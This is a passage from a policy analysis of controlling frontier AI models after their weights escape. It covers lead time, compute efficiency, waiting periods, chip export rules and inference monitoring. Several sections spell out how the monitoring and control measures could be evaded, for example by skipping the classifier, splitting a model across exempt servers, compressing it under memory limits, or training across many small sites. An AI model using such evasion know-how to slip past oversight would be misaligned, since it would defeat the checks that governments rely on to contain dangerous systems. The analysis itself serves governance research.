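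An escaped model can become more capable even if nobody changes its weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways this happens. One is the extra inference that Ord discusses. Another is better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up a job and feeds results back to it. A third is access to special assets that the developer did not have when it tested the model.

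Scaffolding made a large difference to Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first system of this kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. An AI developer built Big Sleep, but Goemans and colleagues list several outside teams, some with few resources, that have built systems to find flaws automatically. Anyone can copy a good scaffold for free once it is published, so someone who holds escaped weights also benefits from the work of thousands of honest programmers.

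Malicious groups build scaffolds too. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate one around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could monitor and close the group's accounts. With its own copy of the weights, the group could have kept improving the scaffold for as long as it liked.

Special assets matter most when the thief is a state. A government may have classified weapons research, secret data on pathogens, or a stock of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have, presumably on narrow tasks. They admit that outsiders cannot measure the effect of classified data. But intelligence services are the most likely to steal frontier weights and also the most likely to have such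 assets, so a stolen model could become more dangerous than it was in the developer's tests.

This makes those tests a poor guide to what an escaped model can do. They are also usually too short. AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. If someone finds a better scaffold after the weights have escaped, the developer can test the model with it but can no longer tighten the safeguards on the escaped copies.

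The main objection to this is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations of scaffolding, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and a weak model usually stays weak even with a clever scaffold. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters but reply that the weakest widely available models keep getting better, so more people can reach a dangerous level with the same tools. The objection is reassuring if an old or small model escapes, but much less so if a frontier model is stolen, because the most complex scaffolds seem to add more to a strong model than to a weak one.

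## What lead time is worth after an escape

Controls that cover only training can still be useful after a model's weights escape, because they make it hard for whoever has the weights to train a better model. Supervised developers will usually have a newer model before long, and other people can prepare before everyone has the escaped one. How useful the controls remain depends on how long people have to prepare and how they use that time.

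### The shortest route sets the lead

Lead time is how long a capability stays with supervised developers before others have it too. Outsiders can get it through theft, a leak, the open release of a comparable model, distillation, or training a model themselves. They need only one of these to work, so

lead time = the shortest of the five delays.

Suppose a developer finishes a model, and outsiders could get the same capability after 1 month through theft, 7 months through open release, 9 through distillation, 12 through a leak, and 20 through independent training.

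| Routes still open | Lead time |
|---|---|
| All five | 1 month |
| All except theft | 7 months |
| Distillation, leak and independent training | 9 months |
| Leak and independent training | 12 months |
| Independent training only | 20 months |

If a government closed every route except theft, its lead would still be one month. Stopping theft alone would gain it six months, after which no other measure would help until it dealt with open release.

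On average, the best open models in early 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Preventing the theft of a newly released model therefore denies the thief a lead of about four months at most, because after that the thief could download an open model that is as good. The lead is longer if the developer used the model internally before release, or if the model is unusually far ahead of the trend. A thief who kept access would take every new model and stay about four months ahead of the public until the access ended.

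The lead also depends on who the outsider is. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and keeps it secret, the developer has no lead over that state but still has its full lead over criminals, who must wait for an open release.

When the delays are uncertain, closing a route that is usually slower can still help. Suppose an open release will come after four months, and distillation will take either two months or six, with equal probability. The lead is then either two months or four, an average of three. Stopping distillation raises the average to four months, even though distillation would be slower half the time. The gain might be larger in practice, because open releases would probably come later without distillation.

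### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Training a model independently gets easier every year, even if no weights escape. Heim and Pilz describe this in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. They define compute efficiency as the AI performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. It rises when chips get faster for their price and when better algorithms need less arithmetic. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

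Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so a developer with a large budget moves further ahead. By the time small developers reach a frontier level of performance, the large ones have passed it.

A simple calculation combines the two. If a follower's budget is r times smaller than the leader's, and efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

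log r ÷ log e years.

Heim and Pilz report that the hardware performance a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet result every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends multiply what a dollar of training can achieve by about 3.6 each year, so e is about 3.6. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 22 months behind. The leader's budget would also become ten times as effective in those 22 months, so the gap would stay the same.

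Real followers are much less than 22 months behind. Some have more than a tenth of the leader's budget, and algorithms for language models may be improving faster than those for images. If they improved 60-fold each year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would be less than seven months behind. Distillation could also cut the delay from 22 months to between six and seven, even at the slower rate of progress, if it gave the fivefold saving used earlier.

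The calculation assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods, but the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which both lengthen their lead. A performance ceiling shortens the lead. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a noticeably better program.

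Whoever obtains escaped weights gains one model but no larger budget for training the next, so they fall behind again when the developer finishes a successor. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others. They want leading developers to use this period to warn governments and supply defensive tools.

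### When a better model can defend against an escaped one

If defenders have a newer model than attackers do, they may be able to stop most attacks. Heim and Pilz give the example of security tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Large developers can also run more copies of their models than a thief can.

Having a better model helps the defender most when attacker and defender compete directly. In chess, a slightly stronger program wins far more often than it loses, and Heim and Pilz think the same probably applies to trading and law. It may also apply to detecting an intruder on a network, since the defender's model can respond to each action the attacker's model takes.

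A better model helps defenders much less if the escaped model can already do everything the attacker needs. A design for a working pathogen remains usable after someone trains a more capable model. The defenders' model might help design a vaccine, but getting the vaccine to the public would still be slow. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers for this kind of reason, even when defenders have superior models.

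Even in software, defenders have to install fixes before their lead runs out. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in hospital equipment on its first day, the manufacturer takes one month to write a fix, and hospitals take six months to install it everywhere. If defenders have a four-month lead, attackers will have a similar model for three months while some hospitals are still exposed. Finding the flaw faster would not close that gap, because installation takes most of the time.

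### Delay as time to prepare

These examples suggest using the lead time to do whatever takes longest. That is the idea behind the "adaptation buffer", a term from Toner's essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The essay responded to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

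The essay distinguishes rules about the frontier from rules about a fixed capability. A government can track who is building the most advanced AI by watching the largest clusters, because frontier development always needs them. Stopping people from making smallpox at home is harder, because it means restricting a level of ability that becomes cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

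Toner would use the available time to make society less vulnerable. For cybersecurity, this might mean helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their defences, and getting new AI security tools into widely used software before attackers have similar models. For biology, it might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing to produce vaccines quickly, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

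Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that such controls also prevent beneficial uses.

One way to make a buffer longer is to delay the spread of a capability. Toner supports limited measures of this kind, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time. The other way is to predict the capability earlier, for instance by testing how much current models help novices with biology. If tests give six months' warning of a dangerous capability and the lead is four months, defenders have ten months to prepare. If someone steals the weights on the day the developer finishes the model, defenders lose the four-month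 lead but will still have had six months to prepare. This makes early warning especially useful to a regime that cannot count on secure weights.

Critics object that preparation may not be fast enough. One commenter on Toner's essay asked why governments should not slow AI down if there is any way to coordinate. Another worried that it might be impossible to switch later from letting models spread to restricting them. Barnett's view that releases are almost impossible to reverse supports that worry.

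Toner concedes much of this. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI systems, Toner is not optimistic about society's chances. New techniques might also suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. The argument also does not cover AI systems that act against people on their own, because society has much less experience of adapting to that.

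Other critics think strict control is too burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. The only such bottleneck for copied weights is the chips that run them.

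Adaptation and control are less opposed than the debate suggests, because defenders who rely on a four-month buffer need the developer to keep the weights secure for those four months. Some of the work on Toner's list would take far longer than that, so governments would have to start it long before a dangerous model exists.

### A moving frontier and a halt

If AI keeps advancing, an escaped model soon falls behind the best models, and its holder loses most of the advantage over rivals and over defenders who have newer ones. But the escaped model keeps its capabilities, and scaffolding and fine-tuning can add to them, so it remains dangerous wherever a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm.

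If governments halt frontier training, supervised developers stop advancing, and an escaped model stays among the best in the world. The access effect still continues as long as chips and algorithms improve. The company with a tenth of the leader's budget would catch up with the frontier after 22 months if nobody stopped it. A halt of more than a few months would therefore probably need the research restrictions in Barnett's plan. Governments might enforce these by tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is easier while few people can advance the frontier.

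A halt could also lengthen the time that weights need the strongest protection. While developers keep releasing better models, each model needs that protection for months, until something similar is public. Under a halt, the best models might need it for as long as the halt lasts. If five developers each face a 5 per cent yearly risk, as in the earlier example, the chance that no weights escape is 46 per cent over three years and 8 per cent over ten.

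But a halt in development gives defenders time to catch up. Suppose developers reach a new dangerous capability every four months, outsiders get each one four months later, and society needs a year from its first appearance to build a defence. Attackers then have each capability for eight months before the defence is ready, and at any time they have two capabilities that nobody can yet defend against. If development stopped, defences against all existing capabilities would be ready within a year, so an escape would do harm mainly during that year.

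The case for a halt is stronger if defences are possible but take longer to build than the lead lasts. Where no good defence exists, as may be true for some engineered pathogens, a halt after the dangerous model has escaped gains much less. It still prevents a more dangerous model from being trained, but the regime has to rely on keeping the escaped model away from people who would misuse it.

### Amodei's waiting period

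Governments could slow AI development without halting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a speed limit instead. Under the proposal, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, once a developer has a significantly more capable model, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

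The proposed wait is shorter than the measured gap of about 120 days. A developer that released a model on the day it was finished would still have one or two months to use it for research before an open model of similar ability appeared. If the agency extended the wait beyond four months, foreign laboratories could be doing research with an equally good open model while the developer was still waiting to use its own.

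A state that stole the model on the first day would get ahead even sooner, because it could start using the model for AI research two or three months before the company that built it. The waiting period therefore makes securing the weights more important without helping to secure them.

A 60-day wait would probably delay superintelligence by months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of 126 days. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would cause a 37-day delay if developers used it throughout. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

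Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is weak confirmation, because both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Lifland belongs to.

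A delay of 126 days is about as long as the gap between closed and open models. If foreign rivals continued at full speed, an American-only delay could use up a lead of that size. But they might slow down too, since some of their progress comes from distilling American models and copying American methods. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so prefers an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China but gives it less weight.

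The rules for a deployment delay determine what the developer has to keep secure during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a delay that starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash of the weights. The auditor can later check which version the developer tested without holding a copy that could leak. The developer could continue training during the wait but use the finished version only for safety testing. Fewer employees would then need access to that version, which might reduce the risk of a leak.

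### How chip limits lengthen the lead

A government can also lengthen the lead by slowing its rivals. American export rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A new US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around those restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026).

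Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A subsidiary abroad counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

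Computing power counts as significant at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, that many chips could perform 2×10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, a fiftieth of what the example model took to train. They could also run about thirty copies of that model, each on three servers. The rule combines the computing power of data centres linked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between connected buildings.

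Early reports suggest that losing these chips would slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas computing. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

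Slower releases of open models generally widen their average gap with the frontier by less than the time added between releases. Suppose a new open model is one month behind the frontier at release and falls further behind until its successor replaces it. If releases come every six months, the gap grows from one month to seven and averages four, while if they come every twelve months, it grows to thirteen and averages seven. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average, or more if each new model is also further behind at release. The gap would widen this much only if the other open developers slowed down too.

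So far this evidence consists mostly of expectations. Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed sources and depends on a complete loss of access, which licences or smuggling might prevent. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 is a more concrete case, but Faisal reports that the company had planned to release it in November and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain the whole delay, though it could push the release into 2027.

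American developers had also made distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek to both measures, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* does the same for Chinese developers in general. This makes it hard to measure the effect of the chip rule alone. But using both measures makes sense if the aim is a longer lead, because a company that lost access to only chips or only distillation could rely more on the other.

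Neither measure stops theft. If the gap grew from four months to nine, a state that stole a new model on its release day would gain nine months over waiting for an open one, rather than four. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also removed the export classification the Biden administration had created for model weights. The United States therefore tightened its control of chips and formally dropped that control on weights on the same day.

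## Extending control to the hardware that runs models

A government that cannot keep weights from escaping can still try to control the machines that run them. Barnett's plan would not regulate inference until a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to check that chips run only approved models, or look for prohibited work such as weapons design. They would also have to supervise even small clusters. Some proposals would regulate inference from the start. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for an international agency that oversees both the training and the running of AI systems, using hardware that reports its computation to the agency.

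### Why monitoring may need secure weights too

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set two conditions for monitoring how a model is used. The authorities must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the required oversight. The first condition is harder to meet. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centres, with security that even the developer cannot get around. They add that this "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

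If so, a government unable to secure weights could not rely on monitoring instead. Monitoring could make a licensed developer follow rules at its own sites, but it would not constrain someone who stole the weights.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss ways to avoid this dependence. A government could require that one necessary part of the model, such as a single layer, run only in a monitored data centre. A thief with the rest of the weights could not use them without that part. But someone still has to guard that layer, and it is easier to steal than the whole model. If the 1.5-terabyte model in the earlier example had 100 equal layers, one layer would be a 15-gigabyte file, which a 1-gigabit-per-second line can send in two minutes. A capable thief might also train a replacement for the missing layer.

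Governments could instead put controls on nearly all the world's AI chips so that the chips run only approved models. This could stop a thief from running a perfect copy of a model, and it is the only option that does not require the weights to be secure. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the controls would take two to six years to develop. They doubt the controls could give strong guarantees, because some chips would not be covered.

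### How ready the measures are

| Measure | What the authorities see | Who must cooperate | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering clusters | Who has enough chips to run a model | Chip owners, sellers and host governments | Possible now for large sites | Small, old or smuggled clusters |
| Allowing only approved models | Evidence of what a chip is running | Data centres, and chipmakers for the stronger versions | Mostly experiments and prototypes | Unregistered machines |
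| Detecting prohibited uses | Requests and answers, or a classifier's verdict on them | Whoever runs the model | Classifiers are in use, but proof that they are running is not ready | Holders who leave the classifier out |
| Checking cloud customers | Identities, payments and usage | Cloud providers | In commercial use | False identities and privately owned hardware |
| Tracking chip locations | Roughly where a chip is | Chipmakers and chip owners | Inspections now, automatic reports with new chips | Old chips, and what any chip is running |

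*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing inference and counts fifteen as deployable. Two more are two or three years away, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. "Deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, which is little indication of how well the measure would stop someone who wanted to evade it.

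Ansari therefore rates the same measures against different adversaries. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a customer with few resources, but only three are adequate against a customer with a state's resources. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate. The ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness of seven measures, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

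Three measures offer partial protection against such a state: secure enclaves, signed records of a model's use of tools, and limits on how much each customer can use. Even partial protection seems too much to expect once weights have escaped. A usage limit restricts only people who still go through a commercial provider, and a signature shows that a record came from the provider's model but doesn't reveal a server that nobody knows about. Ansari accepts that nobody can monitor a published model on a private machine through these channels, and says that governments would then have to fall back on controlling the chips.

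### From training clusters to single servers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes registering every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. On the first day, the authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and send staff to the major data centres to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. They would then monitor smaller clusters. Most chips would be registered quickly because large sites hold most of them, but finding most of the clusters would take longer.

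This order makes sense for a limit on training, since the clusters left until last are the least useful for a large run. But each of them may still be able to run an escaped model. In the earlier example, training took 38,400 chips and running the model took 24, so one training cluster has enough chips to run 1,600 copies at once.

Random inspections also become much less effective. In the earlier example, inspectors who examined 100 chips out of 100,000 were almost certain to catch a secret training run on 5,000 of them. If the secret job is instead a single copy of a model running on 24 chips, the same inspection has a 2.4 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspectors would have to examine nearly 12,000 chips.

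Electricity use would not reveal such a small group of chips either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide even that. At the same rate, 24 chips would use as much power as about 26 homes.

A limit based on arithmetic speed can miss hardware that runs large models well. Nineteen of Nvidia's older A100 chips have enough memory for the example file but count as only six H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cover the nineteen A100s but not a standard eight-GPU server with 640 gigabytes, which could hold a model of about 1.2 trillion weights at half a byte each. Someone with the larger example model could also try to compress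 it by about 15 per cent to get under the limit.

Rahman is mainly concerned with training. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then combine their changes over the internet. This needs far less communication than ordinary training. Rahman simulated training over home-quality connections for up to two years, with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site. In this simulation, a developer could exceed the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware at two sites. Reaching the EU's 10^25 would take $31 million and 34 sites, and California's 10^26 would take $3.8 billion and 4,706 sites.

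The models would be worse than these totals suggest, because the method wastes compute. Rahman estimates that the run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that an ordinary data centre could match with about 2×10^25 FLOP. The largest real run of this type used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, so the higher figures are extrapolations. But the agreement's limit is only about twice what that run used, so the finding that small clusters could exceed it is fairly reliable.

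The memory limit would make evasion harder but not prevent it. According to Rahman, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 per cent more. More sites also mean more staff who might report the project and more purchases for investigators to notice. Rahman therefore recommends combining the limit with rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a chip registry with location checks. Rahman gives the registry the best rating, which is high against companies and criminals and medium against states.

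Most of these measures depend on the evader running a large operation, but someone running one copy of an escaped model needs only one site, a few chips and perhaps no staff.

The holder could also divide the model between two exempt servers in different places. Ansari notes that networks already exist that split a single request between machines. For every token, the first server would send its intermediate results to the second. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, these are 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, so a connection of 100 megabits a second could carry them for about 380 tokens a second. If each round trip took 100 milliseconds, a single user would get at most 10 tokens a second, enough for a thousand-token answer in under two minutes.

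### Checking what a chip is running

Inspectors can visit registered clusters, but they also need to know what the chips there are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that the operator declare each job as training or inference and state which parts of memory hold the weights and data. Software on the cluster would check the declaration, but a tampered chip might still send or receive data without logging it.

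*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor that issues receipts. A receipt could show that a model had passed the required tests and ran with its safeguards on. An operator could also add up the receipts to show that permitted work had used all of a data centre's capacity.

Operators' accounts of how their chips are used have to be much more exact for inference than for training. If an operator with 38,400 chips cannot account for 1 per cent of their time, that is equivalent to 384 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time but enough to run 16 copies of one.

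Other methods monitor the cluster from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches those records. This doesn't require trusting the chips, but it works only at a site where inspectors can monitor every connection.

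Inspectors could also measure electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that the current a GPU draws distinguishes training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families the classifier was not trained on. If a similar test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest recordings, inspectors who checked 10,000 servers each day would get 300 false alarms. After an escape, inspectors would also need to know which model a chip is running, not just that it is running one.

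A signature check comes closer to answering that. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, record the chips doing approved work, and later look for anything that differs from those recordings. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in under two years. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* points out that the check is no more reliable than the recordings it starts from. It also reveals little about content, because a model answering questions about sport looks much like the same model answering questions about hacking. A fine-tuned copy of an approved model would probably look the same as the original, since it has the same size and design.

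Someone has to examine the requests and answers to detect prohibited uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country write a classifier and another run it, sending back only a verdict of "permitted" or "not permitted". They expect this to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of inference. The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious project would need many requests. If each prohibited request had an independent 5 per cent chance of being caught, a project that made 100 of them would have a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The chances are probably not independent, though, because someone who finds wording that gets past the classifier can keep using it.

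Somebody must also review the flagged requests, perhaps a multinational committee working on isolated computers. If there were a billion requests a day and one in 10,000 was wrongly flagged, the committee would have 100,000 harmless requests to review daily. Ansari adds that reading individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how far privacy laws allow it.

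Someone who runs a stolen copy of the model can leave out the classifier. To ensure that every request passes through the classifier, Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights inside the data centre and closely monitor the chips there. This again depends on keeping the weights secure.

### Checking customers and locating chips

Cloud providers already collect some of the information a regulator would want. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify their account holders and keep traceable records, though not to the standard of a bank's identity checks. OpenAI, for instance, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none.

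These checks are easier for training, which involves a small number of large customers, than for inference, where programs send huge numbers of small requests. A determined customer can hide behind fraudulent accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that used thousands of them. A company that only rents out chips may know who its customers are but not which models they run.

Customer checks would cover more people if fewer people owned AI chips. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips in large data centres instead. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored clouds would keep more users where someone can audit them, but expects those who want to avoid oversight to go elsewhere.

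For chips that people do own, a registry could record each one's location, and the chip could confirm it. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner who extracted the key could have another device answer from the expected place. Barnett wants chips to stop working unless they report their location, because owners could otherwise switch the reports off.

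Rahman notes that chips already in use lack this feature and that many cannot get it through an update, which will leave a gap until those chips wear out or become obsolete. Even a perfect system would show only where a chip is, so regulators would still need a way to see what it was running.

### Hardware sold for inference

If governments control only training, they have a reason to encourage hardware that can run models but cannot train them. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on inference-only chips, which people could use freely while the authorities monitored other chips. Some existing inference chips lack operations needed for training, but a capable state could probably work around this.

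Another proposal is to divide ordinary chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections would carry questions and answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training.

Both ideas assume that the models people run are safe. After an escape, hardware that the government had encouraged as harmless could run the dangerous model. A group of 128 H100s has enough memory for six copies of the example model. Governments could keep that model out by limiting groups to fewer than nineteen H100s, but honest users of large models would lose access too. A government that wants to keep the option of controlling inference therefore has a reason to require registration for purchases of inference chips.

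The variety of chip designs makes this harder. According to Rahman's figures, 57 of Google's TPU v4 chips or 49 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips fall just below the 16-H100 limit on speed. These sets have 1,824 and 3,136 gigabytes of memory respectively, more than the example model needs. The proposed memory limit would cover both, but it counts only high-bandwidth memory, the fast type in most data-centre AI chips, so a machine that used another type could fall outside it. Inspectors who rely on electrical signatures would also need new recordings for each type of chip.

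### Personal computers

Shavit objects that exhaustively enforcing rules on model use through hardware would mean surveilling and policing people's own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A system that checked every computer for forbidden models would have to inspect private files or activity, and a government could use the same system to look for other things. Shavit's design therefore regulates training and covers only specialised data-centre chips.

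One reply is that the most capable models do not run well on personal computers. The example file would fill the memory of 63 Nvidia RTX 4090s, which are high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. A government could therefore control data-centre hardware without controlling personal computers. Scher and Thiergart add that this approach might still work if consumer hardware could run the model only very slowly.

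The reply holds for now, but each dangerous capability is likely to fit on smaller machines over time. As Gomes points out, free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models at home. If a dangerous capability reached consumer graphics cards as quickly as the general capabilities that Epoch AI measured in 2025, controls on data-centre hardware might delay its spread by a year or less. Governments would then have to choose between relying on other defences and extending the controls to personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

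### Comparing this with not training the model

Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult and that not training it would be far less burdensome. Both policies require governments to find and monitor large clusters. Containment also requires them to monitor thousands of small ones, in many more countries, for as long as the model remains dangerous. Barnett says that if rival states did not trust the monitoring, their last resort might be to switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. They would then also lose the use of harmless models.

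Not training the model also loses whatever good it would have done. That loss might be large for a model that could cure diseases as well as help to cause them, and Barnett does not try to estimate it. The comparison is most convincing for models so dangerous that a single escape would force governments to attempt these controls. In the earlier example of five licensed developers, the chance of at least one escape within three years was 54 per cent. A government deciding whether to license such models on those terms should therefore count slightly more than half the burden of attempting containment as a reason against licensing.
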